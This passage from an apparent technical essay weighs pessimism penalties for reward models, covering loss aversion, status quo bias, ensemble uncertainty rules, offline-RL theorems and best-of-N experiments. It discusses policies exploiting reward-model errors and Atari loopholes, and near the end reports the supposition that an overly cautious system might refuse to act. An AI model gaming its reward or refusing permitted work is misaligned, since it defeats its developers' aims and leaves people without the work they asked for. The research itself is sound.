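This is a better argument for the third premise than the one about random changes, because it applies even to competent plans. But it doesn't show how large a change has to be before it does harm. If the side effects were only 1 unit, the plan could be ten times its original size before the gain disappeared.

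A planner's skill also changes which success rate we should start from. For a proposal from a skilled planner, we should start from how often such proposals succeed. Almost every arrangement of matter would be terrible for people, but that rate would apply only if we chose an arrangement at random. A positive result from a test as accurate as the one in Kohavi's slides raises a 10% starting chance of success to 78%, but it raises a one-in-a-million chance only to about 3 in 100,000.

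Dearnaley's best reply is that a planner's skill may not extend to states far from anything people have experienced, and that a planner comparing thousands of options will tend to choose one it overrates.

These are good reasons for caution, but they would apply even if unfamiliar states were just as good on average as the present one. The third premise adds most to the case for caution when a plan could irreversibly damage something nearly everyone depends on.

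## What loss aversion and status quo bias show

People are often wary of change, but they also turn down changes for reasons other than expecting a bad result. Their wariness may support the third premise, and give an AI system reason to distrust big changes, to the extent that they learned it from long experience of big changes going badly.

### Loss aversion

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. It is a central part of prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In a common version of the theory, the value a person places on winning or losing an amount x is

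gain of x: x^ρ

loss of x: −λ · x^ρ

Gains and losses are changes from a reference point, usually what the person has now. The loss aversion coefficient, λ, is how many times more a loss weighs than an equal gain. If λ is 2 and ρ is 1, losing $100 weighs as much as winning $200. Such a person will refuse a coin toss that pays $150 on heads and loses $100 on tails, even though it gains $25 on average. Someone whose λ is below 1 is loss tolerant and will accept some bets that lose money on average.

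Unlike loss aversion, risk aversion can occur when there is nothing to lose. In the formula, it comes from ρ. If ρ is 0.5, a person prefers a sure $30 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, whatever their λ. To tell the two apart, researchers need some bets that involve only gains and others that mix gains with losses.

Loss aversion is also different from a belief that things will go badly. A person who refuses the coin toss knows that the odds are even and isn't predicting tails. The argument for pessimism depends on the claim that unfamiliar outcomes will turn out worse than a reward model predicts.

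### How strong it is

The most widely used estimate of λ, 2.25, comes from a 1992 study in which Tversky and Kahneman questioned 25 graduate students about bets with no real money at stake. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

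A few very high estimates pull the mean up. In a working-paper version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), the median was 1.69, and about 94% of the estimates were above 1. Two earlier, narrower reviews found weaker loss aversion. One, on shoppers' choices between brands, put λ between 1.49 and 1.73. The other used the raw data from 17 articles on bets that mix gains and losses, and estimated λ at 1.31.

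These averages may not describe most people. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a coin toss that would win them $10 or lose them $12. The bet loses $1 on average, so if we ignore risk aversion, only someone with a λ below 0.83 should accept it. In this sample, 60% accepted, compared with 28% of 437 university students. Economists who predicted the results were almost exactly right about the students, but expected only 30% of the general population to accept.

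The researchers then used a longer series of questions, adapted to each person's earlier answers, to separate loss aversion from risk aversion. In three representative surveys of 3,000 people total, 57%, 47% and 55% of participants were loss tolerant. In the matching student samples, the shares were 32%, 22% and 16%.

A general fondness for gambling doesn't explain this loss tolerance. Only 39% of the representative sample preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, although the bet is worth $7.50 on average. The results more likely differ from earlier work because most earlier studies used students and some couldn't have detected loss tolerance. One survey of a general population offered people 56 lotteries, none of which lost money on average, so nobody had the chance to accept a bad bet. Still, the stakes in Chapman and colleagues' coin toss were small, and someone who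 is willing to risk losing $12 may feel differently about losing a home.

### Status quo bias

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, showed that people stick with their current arrangements more often than one would expect from the merits of the options. They found this in university employees' real choices of health and retirement plans, and in experiments that varied only which option was described as already in place.

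In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of those experiments with two groups of a little over 300 Americans. In one scenario, participants divided a safety budget between cars and highways. Some saw four possible splits with no further information. Others read that one of the splits, such as 70% for cars and 30% for highways, was the current policy. For almost every split, the odds of choosing it were at least two and a half times higher when it was the current policy than when another split was.

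The bias also appeared when people chose between investments and between jobs at different colleges, although many of the differences for individual options were not statistically significant. It mostly did not appear when they chose the colour of a car they had ordered, although the 1988 study had found a clear bias in that choice too.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of California electricity customers that suggests status quo bias isn't just a belief that change goes badly. Two groups, one with much more reliable service than the other, ranked the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had, and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service. Few customers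 in either group wanted the service that the other group already had and mostly preferred.

Loss aversion can produce this pattern. Suppose job A's higher pay is worth 3 points and job B's shorter commute is worth 2. If people weigh losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2), someone in job B who considers switching sees a gain of 3 and a loss that weighs 4, so they stay. Someone in job A sees a gain of 2 and a loss that weighs 6, so they also stay. Both have the same tastes and information, and neither expects the other job to be worse than it looks.

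Other causes probably contribute. People often regret a bad result more when they caused it by acting than when they did nothing, and they may simply like what they are used to. Xiao and colleagues conclude that no single explanation is enough.

### An experiment with coin tosses

If people are too attached to the status quo, those who are nudged into a change should end up better off. The economist Steven Levitt tested this in *Heads or Tails* (2020), using a website for people struggling with a decision. Visitors chose a question, such as whether to quit their job, and the site tossed a virtual coin for them. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. Levitt surveyed the visitors two and six months later, and also surveyed friends or relatives some of them had named.

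The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. Surprisingly many people followed the result. For important decisions like these, heads raised the chance of making the change by about 11 percentage points.

People who made an important change were about one point happier after six months than people who didn't, on what seems to have been a ten-point scale. (The paper also calls it a seven-point scale, but the average answer was about 7.) That comparison can mislead, because the two groups differed in other ways, such as age and income. The coin solves this problem, since chance alone decided who got heads. Levitt's estimate is in essence

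effect of the change = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

For important decisions, the top of this fraction was about 0.24 points and the bottom about 0.11, so making the change raised happiness by about 2.15 points. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 0.9 to 3.4. At two months the estimate was 0.55 points, which could be chance. Less important decisions, like whether to dye one's hair, showed no sign of a benefit at either time.

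Because the calculation divides by a small number, it multiplies any bias in the 0.24 points by about nine. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six, partly because many people dropped out and partly because the experiment ended before 3,655 participants were due their second survey. The six-month result for important decisions is based on 2,874 people.

The dropouts would bias the results most if happier people were more likely to respond among those who got heads, and unhappier people were more likely to respond among those who got tails. Levitt used the friends' reports to check for this and found no evidence of it. But the six-month check included only about 100 to 150 people in each group, which is too few to rule out a moderate bias.

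Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to close decisions. Levitt advertised for people who were having trouble deciding, and the average participant put the chance of making the change at 42%. Most of them chose as they would have done anyway, so the estimate describes only the minority whose decision the coin changed. If these people had judged their options well, the change and the status quo should have been about equally good for them. The finding that the change was better suggests that they were too reluctant to make it, not that contented employees should resign. Levitt similarly notes that forcing randomly chosen couples to divorce would tell us little about couples who are close to divorcing.

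The participants were also unusual. They tended to be young, male and well educated, and many were fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast who liked the idea of letting a coin decide. They were considering changes that millions of people had already made. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that some people are too cautious about familiar changes, but very weak evidence about unfamiliar outcomes such as cities on Mars.

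### When caution is rational

Some economists argue that biases like these help people make better decisions. In *Perceiving Prospects Properly*, Steiner and Stewart (2016) apply the optimizer's curse, which economists also call the winner's curse, to noise in people's perception. They find that the best perception is distorted to compensate for the curse. In their model, the distortion gives too much weight to unlikely events, as people do in prospect theory. An earlier version (Steiner and Stewart, 2014) also listed status quo bias among the useful distortions, but the summary of the published version doesn't mention it.

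A small example shows when a preference for the status quo would help. Suppose changes of a certain kind are worth 1 point less than the status quo on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and a person's estimates of them have random errors that also have a standard deviation of 1. The reliability of the estimates is then 0.5, and the shrinkage formula gives

expected true value = −1 + 0.5 × (estimate + 1)

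A change that looks 3 points better than the status quo is on average only 1 point better, and one that looks 1 point better is on average no better. A sensible person would therefore turn down any change that looks less than 1 point better, and an onlooker might well call this status quo bias.

If changes were on average as good as the status quo, the expected true value would be half the estimate. The person should then expect less from a change that looks good, but still make it. In this simple model, noisy judgement justifies an extra hurdle for change only if changes are on average worse than the status quo. So the explanation depends on the third premise and isn't separate evidence for it.

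Caution is also rational in other models. *Rationally Biased Learning* (De Lara, 2017) examines someone who makes repeated decisions without fully observing the situation, and finds conditions under which the best strategy includes a preference for the status quo and extra attention to bad outcomes. *Endowment as a Blessing* (Frenkel, Heller and Teper, 2012) examines barter. A trader who offers you a goat may know something about it that you don't, and people tend to forget this. If they also overvalue what they already own, the two mistakes can cancel out, and they trade as if they were rational. The "winner's curse" has a slightly different meaning here, because it comes from what other people know rather than from noise in one's own estimates. Frenkel and colleagues suggest that natural selection could have preserved both biases together.

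These models all show that some caution could be useful, but they don't show that people have the right amount. If Levitt's result is correct, at least some people are too cautious.

A simpler reason for caution is that the change itself has drawbacks. Suppose a new job would be worth 2 points a year more than the present one, but moving house and leaving friends behind would take away 5 points. The person would come out ahead only in the third year. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tried to exclude such drawbacks from their scenarios, for instance by stating that taxes and fees would be insignificant, and still found a bias. Xiao and colleagues suspect that participants assumed some drawbacks anyway. This would fit their weak result for car colours, where a buyer can switch just by telling the dealer.

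Transition costs make a change less valuable, so people who allow for them aren't making a mistake. A reward model that has learned to allow for them from people's judgments will already give such changes lower scores, so no further penalty for transition costs is needed.

### Learning from bad luck

People can also become too cautious through ordinary learning from experience. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. People and organisations repeat what has worked and drop what hasn't. If something new goes badly the first time, they don't try it again, so they never find out whether they were unlucky.

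Suppose people have a usual restaurant worth 5 points, and a new one is also worth 5 on average, but each meal there is equally likely to be worth 3 or 7. About half of the people who try it get a 7 first and go back until they learn that it is worth 5, while the rest get a 3, never return, and go on believing that it is worth 3. The average belief is therefore 4, which underestimates the new restaurant by 1 point, even though nobody misjudged a meal.

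The effect is strongest for options that are new or have outcomes that vary a lot. Denrell and March found that it weakens when learners adapt more slowly or remember less reliably, because they then give a disappointing option more chances. However, they also stay longer with options that really are bad. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that trying an option less often once it seems inferior is enough to produce the negative bias, even if people never abandon the option completely.

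People choose options they overrate and then learn from experience that they were wrong, but they avoid options they underrate, so those mistakes persist. This is nearly the reverse of the optimizer's curse. People may therefore be wary of novelty partly because they had bad luck with unfamiliar options and didn't try them again.

The same thing could happen to a reward model that keeps learning while a policy trains on its scores. In the Atari experiments, continuing feedback corrected loopholes because the policies kept using them. But if the reward model wrongly gives a low score to a good but unusual way of playing, the policy stops playing that way, and the judge sees few clips that could correct the error. Continuing feedback should therefore remove overestimates more reliably than underestimates.

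### The reversal test

To tell a justified preference for the status quo from mere attachment to it, Bostrom and Ord propose asking about a change in the opposite direction. Their example is a medically safe way of raising human intelligence. Many people think the consequences would be bad on balance because, for instance, people might get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask those who object whether it would be good to lower intelligence instead.

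Most people who oppose raising human intelligence would also oppose lowering it. This commits them to the view that human intelligence is already at or very near its best possible level. That would be a remarkable coincidence, since intelligence could have had many other values, and under the reversal test they have to explain it.

The reversal test doesn't prove that people who oppose changing a quantity in either direction are wrong. They can often give a good explanation, according to the paper quoted on LessWrong's *reversal test* page. One is that any change has transition costs. Another is that something has already adjusted the quantity to its best level, as evolution has done with body temperature.

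Fisher's geometric model gives a rough idea of when the test is informative. In the earlier example with 100 traits, a random change of size 0.2 helps 46% of the time, and so does the opposite change. The two can't both help, so there is a 92% chance that one of them does. Someone who rejects small changes in both directions is therefore usually wrong about one of them. For changes of size 2, each direction helps only 16% of the time, so there is a 68% chance that both do harm. For size 4, that chance rises to about 95%. The test is therefore a good check on opposition to small changes, but it gives little reason to doubt someone who thinks that two large, opposite changes would both do harm.

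### What cautious raters would teach a reward model

A reward model trained on the judgments of people who undervalue change will learn to undervalue it too. Suppose a plan brings gains worth 3 points and losses worth 2, compared with leaving things alone. Its net value is +1, so under the Bradley–Terry formula people should choose it 73% of the time. Raters who weight losses by λ = 1.955 would value it at 3 − 1.955 × 2 = −0.91 and choose it only 29% of the time. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will underestimate the plan by 1.91 points, and a pessimism penalty would make this error larger.

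Whether this is an error depends on what the reward model should predict, as it did with raters' taste for familiar text. Losses may hurt more than equal gains please, in which case −0.91 is the plan's true value. Bostrom and Ord allow for this when they discuss an experiment in which students were given either a mug or a bar of chocolate and then offered a swap. About 90% kept whichever gift they had happened to receive. They may have become fond of their gifts, and it isn't irrational to keep something for that reason. But a rater judging a plan for other people should estimate how those people would feel about it, and could get that wrong.

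The error also depends on who the raters are. If half the population is loss tolerant, some raters will overvalue plans that risk a loss. A rater with a λ of 0.8 would value the same plan at +1.4, which is 0.4 points too high. Students would probably teach a reward model more caution than a representative sample would. People who compare two chatbot answers have nothing of their own to lose, so they may show less loss aversion than people betting their own money.

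None of this supports the second premise, that reward models tend to overestimate unfamiliar outcomes. Loss aversion describes how people weigh gains and losses, not how accurate a reward model's predictions are. People could be extremely loss averse even if reward models were accurate or too pessimistic. If loss aversion affects a reward model's errors at all, it should usually do so through the judgments the model is trained on, and loss-averse judgments lower the model's predictions.

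People may have evolved to be cautious because their own estimates are noisy, and a reward model with noisy estimates may need the same protection. This is a reasonable argument for correcting the effect of selection, the fourth premise, but a model trained on cautious judgments may already have some of that protection. In the earlier example, a change that looked 3 points better than the status quo was really worth 1. If raters already make that correction, the reward model learns to predict 1. A developer who then applies the same formula to the model's prediction gets zero, so the corrected reward no longer favors a change that is worth 1 point.

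Developers could check for inherited status quo bias by adapting Xiao and colleagues' experiment. They would have the reward model score the same two budgets several times, changing only which one the prompt describes as current policy. If switching budgets would cost nothing, the difference between their scores should stay the same. If each budget consistently scored higher when described as current policy, that would show that the model had learned to favour the status quo. Comparing its scores with the raters' choices would show whether it had learned this from them.

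## How a pessimism penalty is calculated and when theory supports it

A pessimism penalty needs a measure of uncertainty, and a single reward model doesn't supply one. The usual solution is an ensemble. Suppose ten separately trained reward models score the same answer, and eight give it 5 while two give it −1. The scores have a standard deviation of 2.4 and a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 5.76. Researchers use several rules to turn such scores into one number:

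| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | average score | 3.8 |
| Minimum | lowest score | −1 |
| Variance penalty | mean − λ × variance | 0.92 with λ = 0.5 |
| Lower confidence bound | mean − λ × standard deviation | 1.4 with λ = 1 |

The mean contains no penalty, although averaging can reduce errors that only one or two models make. With the minimum, one low score can rule out an answer, and adding models can never raise the result. The other two rules usually give scores between the mean and the minimum, and λ sets the size of their penalty. If a developer doubles every score, the standard deviation doubles but the variance quadruples, so a λ that worked for the variance penalty will be too large.

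All these rules depend on disagreement. If all ten models give a piece of gibberish a 5, every rule returns 5.

Some methods measure unfamiliarity instead. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. This network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and the method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) penalises answers whose internal representation lies far from those of the starting model's answers. Both methods need only one reward model, but they can penalise an unusual answer that the reward model scores accurately.

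### One formula behind the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. Imagine an opponent who wants the answer to look bad and can change how much weight each model gets. The opponent pays a charge for this, equal to β times the KL divergence between the new weights q and the original weights p. The pessimistic score is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

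pessimistic score = minimum over q of [average of r under q + β · KL(q ‖ p)]

To solve this, let q* be the weights we get by multiplying each model's original weight by e^(−r/β) and rescaling so that they add up to one. Writing out the KL terms gives

average of r under q + β · KL(q ‖ p) = β · KL(q ‖ q*) − β · log(average of e^(−r/β))

where the last average uses the original weights. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of weights are the same. The opponent therefore does best by choosing q*, and

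pessimistic score = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β))

When β is 1, the opponent in the example raises the combined weight of the two models that disagree with the rest from 20% to 99%. The weighted average falls to −0.94, and adding the penalty of 1.54 for changing the weights gives a total of 0.60.

When β is very large, changing the weights costs too much and the score approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, changing them costs almost nothing and the score approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes

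pessimistic score = mean − variance / (2β)

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For the ten models, the exact formula and this Gaussian version give:

| β | Exact pessimistic score | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −1.96 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −25.0 |

At β = 0.5, the Gaussian version is already below all ten models' scores. A normal distribution has no lower limit, but none of the models scored the answer below −1.

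Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version as a default for small ensembles, because the shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a handful of scores. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

They also set β equal to the weight of the policy's KL penalty (τ in the earlier formulas), but note that the two could differ. If the two are equal, a developer who loosens the KL penalty also makes the penalty for disagreement harsher, even if the reward models are as reliable as before.

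### The same formula with the sign reversed

When reward models disagree about r, one can average e^(r/β), the factor by which the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies an answer's probability. With β at 1, this factor is about 148 for each of the eight models that gave a 5 and 0.37 for each of the other two. The average is about 119, which corresponds to a score of 4.78. In general,

optimistic score = β · log(average of e^(r/β))

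Hahami and colleagues derive an optimistic score from a Bayesian argument that treats e^(r/β) as proportional to the probability that an answer is optimal. For a normal distribution of reward estimates, this score is the mean *plus* the variance divided by 2β. Disagreement between reward estimates can therefore raise a score or lower it, depending on the formula, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify pessimism. Hahami and colleagues prefer the pessimistic version, which lowers the score, because they want to stop policies from exploiting reward models' errors.

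Maximising expected value doesn't justify either version, because when the reward is uncertain, the expected value of the usual training objective depends only on the mean reward. If the ten scores fairly represent what the answer might be worth, a developer who wants the highest expected reward should use their mean, 3.8, whatever β is.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, give an intuitive case for caution. When two answers have almost the same score but the slightly higher score is much less certain, they think it is more reasonable to choose the other answer. Shrinkage, which moves less certain scores further towards the average for such answers, favours the same choice if both scores are above that average. If both are below it, shrinkage raises the less certain score more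 and favours the answer with that score.

### Dearnaley's rule for large searches

Dearnaley's argument for a penalty is based on selection. He proposes a lower confidence bound that becomes stricter as the system searches through more options:

score for ranking = mean − L × standard deviation

Here L is the average, in standard deviations, of the highest of N normally distributed errors, which is about 4.9 when N is a million. N includes only options with independent errors, so a thousand versions of a plan that all depend on the same doubtful assumption may count as one. In a later post, Dearnaley also leaves out of N any options too poor to win even with a large error in their favour.

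In the earlier example with 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar options, L is about 2.75. The rule lowers the best-looking unfamiliar option from 5.61 to 0.12 and the best-looking familiar one from 2.80 to 1.43. The system then correctly picks the familiar one.

But the rule doesn't account for how much the options' true values vary. If the true values of the unfamiliar options had a standard deviation of 1.8 instead of 1, the best-looking one would be worth about 3.0 on average, compared with 2.24 for the familiar one. Dearnaley's rule would still rank the familiar option higher, by 1.43 to 1.26. Shrinkage with the correct prior would give the right choice in both cases.

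Dearnaley accepts that a perfect Bayesian reasoner wouldn't need his rule. He argues that any real system only approximates Bayesian reasoning, so its estimates contain errors, and that it may be possible to estimate the likely size of these errors but not their direction. This is a reasonable defence when there is no estimate of how much the options vary in value. With a rough estimate of that variation, the system can use the likely size of its errors to shrink its estimates instead of applying the rule.

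### Shah's reply

Shah thought Dearnaley's proposal might be mixing up the optimizer's curse, the value of asking for information, and risk aversion. He didn't see how a system would identify which options need a larger correction for the optimizer's curse. An ensemble could identify them if its models disagree more when their errors are larger.

He argued that a system uncertain about what people want will ask them even without being told to be careful. Suppose a robot can cook a family's usual dinner, worth 5 points, or a new stew that is equally likely to be worth 12 or 0. Cooking the stew without asking is worth 6 on average. If the robot can first ask whether the family would like the stew, and asking loses half a point, it can cook the stew when the answer is yes and the usual dinner when the answer is no. That plan is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 = 8 on average, so a robot that maximises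 expected value will ask first.

A robot that ranks plans by their worst case won't ask the family whether they would like the stew. In the worst case they wouldn't, and they get the usual dinner with half a point deducted for asking, which leaves 4.5 points. Making the usual dinner without asking gives them 5. This kind of pessimism can prevent the investigation that Dearnaley wants a system to carry out.

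Shah uses "risk aversion" to mean programming a system to be more cautious than expected value requires. He doubted that this was necessary in principle, though he thought developers might want it as a safety margin. Dearnaley replied that a sufficiently rational agent should already take all of this into account. Shah's main reservation was that even if we knew how a system should reason, we wouldn't know how to make a neural network reason that way.

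Some research on offline reinforcement learning also avoids a built-in penalty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) does so with a Bayesian approach. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that keep several hypotheses about their environment and explore when they expect the value of the information to outweigh the downsides of gathering it.

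### What pessimism guarantees when the data are fixed

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves the best-known theorem in favour of a penalty, for systems that can't collect more data. Each estimate of an option's value has a margin of error, set wide enough that all the true values probably lie within their margins. The system subtracts each option's margin from its estimate and picks the option with the highest result. If the true values do lie within their margins, the option picked in a single choice is worse than the best one by at most twice the best option's margin. For a series of choices, the limit is twice the expected sum of the margins for the choices made under the best policy.

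Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give a short proof for a single choice:

value(chosen) ≥ estimate(chosen) − margin(chosen) ≥ estimate(best) − margin(best) ≥ value(best) − 2 × margin(best)

The first and last steps hold because each true value is within its margin. The middle step holds because the chosen option has the highest estimate after subtraction.

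The final limit doesn't include the chosen option's margin. However many poorly understood options there are, they can't cause an error larger than this limit. A system that uses the raw estimates lacks this protection, because it may choose an option that looked good in its only trial.

The theorem supports a penalty even if unfamiliar options aren't usually overrated or usually worse (the second and third premises of the argument for pessimism), because its margins extend equally far in both directions. But the margins must cover the errors. Jin and colleagues show how to calculate such margins when rewards and the effects of actions depend linearly on known features, but nothing guarantees that margins calculated for a neural reward model will cover its errors.

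Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-N for language models can get worse when N is too large, because a reward model with a small average error can still be badly wrong about rare answers.

Their alternative penalizes a policy based on the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. A KL penalty uses the logarithm of that ratio, which is much smaller than the ratio itself when a rare answer becomes far more likely. In the earlier example of a policy that gave one-in-a-million answers 1% of the time, the KL was about 0.08, while the average ratio was about 100. They prove that, with a suitable weight on this penalty, the results don't deteriorate as N grows, and that no other method can guarantee much better results from the same information.

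Barla and colleagues prove a related result for an ensemble of policies trained on separate parts of the comparison data. Their method makes an answer likely only if every policy in the ensemble gives it a reasonable probability. In a simplified setting, it does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies' answers poorly.

### When other rules do as well

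These guarantees don't show that pessimism is better than the alternatives. Xiao and colleagues compared it with a neutral rule, which uses the estimates unchanged, and an optimistic rule, which adds the margin instead of subtracting it. Suppose the robot's estimate for a familiar roast is within 0.5 points of the truth and its estimate for an untried stew is within 4. The most it can lose by choosing the wrong dish is:

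| Rule | If the roast is better | If the stew is better |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 1 | 8 |
| Neutral | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Optimistic | 8 | 1 |

Pessimism protects best when the familiar dish is better, and optimism when the unfamiliar one is. The neutral rule has the smallest worst case in this example. Xiao and colleagues prove more generally that, with suitable margins, all three rules come close to the smallest worst-case loss any rule can achieve. The theorem ignores constant factors, so 4.5 and 8 count as similar. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can be close to the best on every problem.

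They do find some reasons to favour pessimism. It works well if the data include many observations of at least one good option, whereas optimism needs many observations of all the bad ones. If there are ten options and a random five are well tested, pessimism has a better guarantee than optimism at least 99.6% of the time. With two options, one of them well tested, the figure is only 50%.

Pessimism also does better if one divides each loss by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value. But this makes large losses count for less when the best option is unfamiliar, and critics of pessimism worry most about those losses.

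A KL penalty can make a separate pessimism penalty less necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a KL penalty of weight τ, the best policy then makes no answer more than e^(1/τ) times as likely as the starting model does. If the comparisons cover the starting model's answers well, they therefore provide some information about everything the policy is likely to write. Wu and colleagues prove that halving the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy takes about twice as many comparisons, with either plain or pessimistic reward estimates.

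However, their bound on the number of comparisons needed with plain estimates includes a factor of e^(2/τ + 1), which is about 148 when τ is 0.5 but about 10^87 when τ is 0.01. The guarantee is therefore of little use when the KL penalty is small.

### Systems that keep learning

The penalty in Jin and colleagues' method is the same quantity that researchers often add to estimates as an exploration bonus when a system can keep learning. The bonus encourages the system to try options it knows little about.

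Suppose a family will eat 100 more dinners, and a new dish has an 80% chance of being 3 points worse than their usual one and a 20% chance of being 2 points better. Trying it once loses them 2 points on average. If it turns out to be better, they can eat it on the other 99 evenings, which adds an average of 0.2 × 2 × 99 = 39.6 points. Under a pessimistic rule based only on the next dinner, they would never try the dish.

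The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes points out that when a system learns continuously, a state stops being unfamiliar once the system has visited it, so the system shouldn't normally spend much time in unfamiliar states. He makes exceptions for irreversible actions and for states the system deliberately avoids exploring.

Dearnaley illustrates the first exception with lava. A program that plays video games can learn about lava by jumping in, because developers give it unlimited lives. A robot with only one life needs to notice lava's heat and glow, suspect that it is like fire, and test the idea by throwing in a twig.

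### A penalty is not a prior

A penalty for uncertainty and an asymmetric prior can lead to the same decision for different reasons. Suppose the usual dinner is worth 5, and a robot's reward model predicts that an untried stew is worth 7, with a typical error of 4. If the robot subtracts a penalty of 4, the stew's score falls to 3 and the robot chooses the usual dinner, even though its best guess of the stew's value is still 7.

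Now suppose the robot applies no penalty but starts with a prior that untried stews are worth 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Combining this prior with the reward model's prediction gives the stew an expected value of 2.3. The robot again makes the usual dinner, but this time because the stew's expected value is lower.

The second robot needs more evidence than the first before it cooks the stew. If further tests still give an estimate of 7 but reduce the typical error to 1, the penalised score rises to 6 and the first robot cooks the stew. The second robot's expected value rises only to 4.5, so it still makes the usual dinner. It cooks the stew when the typical error falls to 0.5, which raises its expected value to 6.

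The prior is also a claim about the world, so tests can contradict it. If the family tries many stews with a predicted value of 7 and their actual value averages about 7, the prior was wrong. That result wouldn't show that the penalty was a mistake, because applying a penalty doesn't mean predicting that uncertain options will be bad.

Dearnaley wants both a cautious lower estimate and a prior with a long lower tail. With such a prior, the average may already be low enough to make a penalty unnecessary. If a stew has a 90% chance of being worth 7 and a 10% chance of being worth −30, its expected value is 3.3, and a robot that maximises expected value will reject it without any penalty. This supports Shah's view that risk aversion isn't needed in principle, provided the system's beliefs about rare disasters are accurate.

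Dearnaley recognised that a strong prior of this kind could make a system useless. He thought that a system with too little experience might ask its developers to turn it off immediately, or refuse to do anything. In that case, he wanted them to give it much more training data without making the prior less cautious.

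## What happened when pessimism penalties were tried

The theorems in favour of pessimism assume that the penalty is large wherever the error might be large. Experiments have to show whether real penalties meet that condition. If a penalty improves the answers a system chooses, the reward model may have been overrating unfamiliar answers in general, or the penalty may only have stopped the system from choosing the answers with the most inflated scores. Most trials don't separate these explanations, and few count the good unusual answers that the penalty rejected.

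### A penalty on atypical answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* tested a penalty in best-of-N. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, generated up to 512 answers to each problem, and OASST, a small reward model, scored them. The penalty was based on the errors of the extra network described earlier, which are larger for unusual answers.

The researchers trained this network on the language model's own answers to GSM8K school arithmetic problems, without marking them right or wrong. They then tested the penalty on new GSM8K problems, on the harder MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The percentages of correct answers were:

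| | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best at any N | 79.3 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| GSM8K, N = 512 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500, best at any N | 11.5 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| MATH-500, N = 512 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard, best at any N | 17.3 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| BigBench-Hard, N = 512 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline in accuracy at large N. The researchers report a 15.5% improvement, but this is a relative figure comparing the best accuracy with the penalty to the final accuracy without it. At N = 512, accuracy was 9.6 percentage points higher with the penalty.

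Using the penalty alone means ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most typical of the 512 answers. Surprisingly, this came within about a point of the combination on GSM8K and beat it on the other two sets. The best weighting tested on GSM8K put 80% on typicality and 20% on the reward model's score.

The reward model must have been a poor judge of the BigBench-Hard problems. Accuracy fell to 1.7% as N grew, so the highest scores went mostly to wrong answers. Random scores would have kept accuracy level, because an answer picked at random from 512 is, on average, as good as any single answer. OASST is similar in size to reward models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and a better reward model might gain less from the penalty.

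Typicality was a useful signal partly because of formatting. The instructions told the language model to put its final number after four hash marks. The researchers explain that most answers to the easier problems contained the right number, but some didn't follow the format. They say the penalty filtered those out. A developer could check for the hash marks with a line of code. The rest of the benefit may come from typical answers being right more often, which would support the third premise of the argument for pessimism, at least for problems like these.

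The measure of typicality also mattered. When the extra network learned to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger extra networks reproduced the reward model's representation more accurately but were slightly worse detectors, probably because they also reproduced it well for strange answers.

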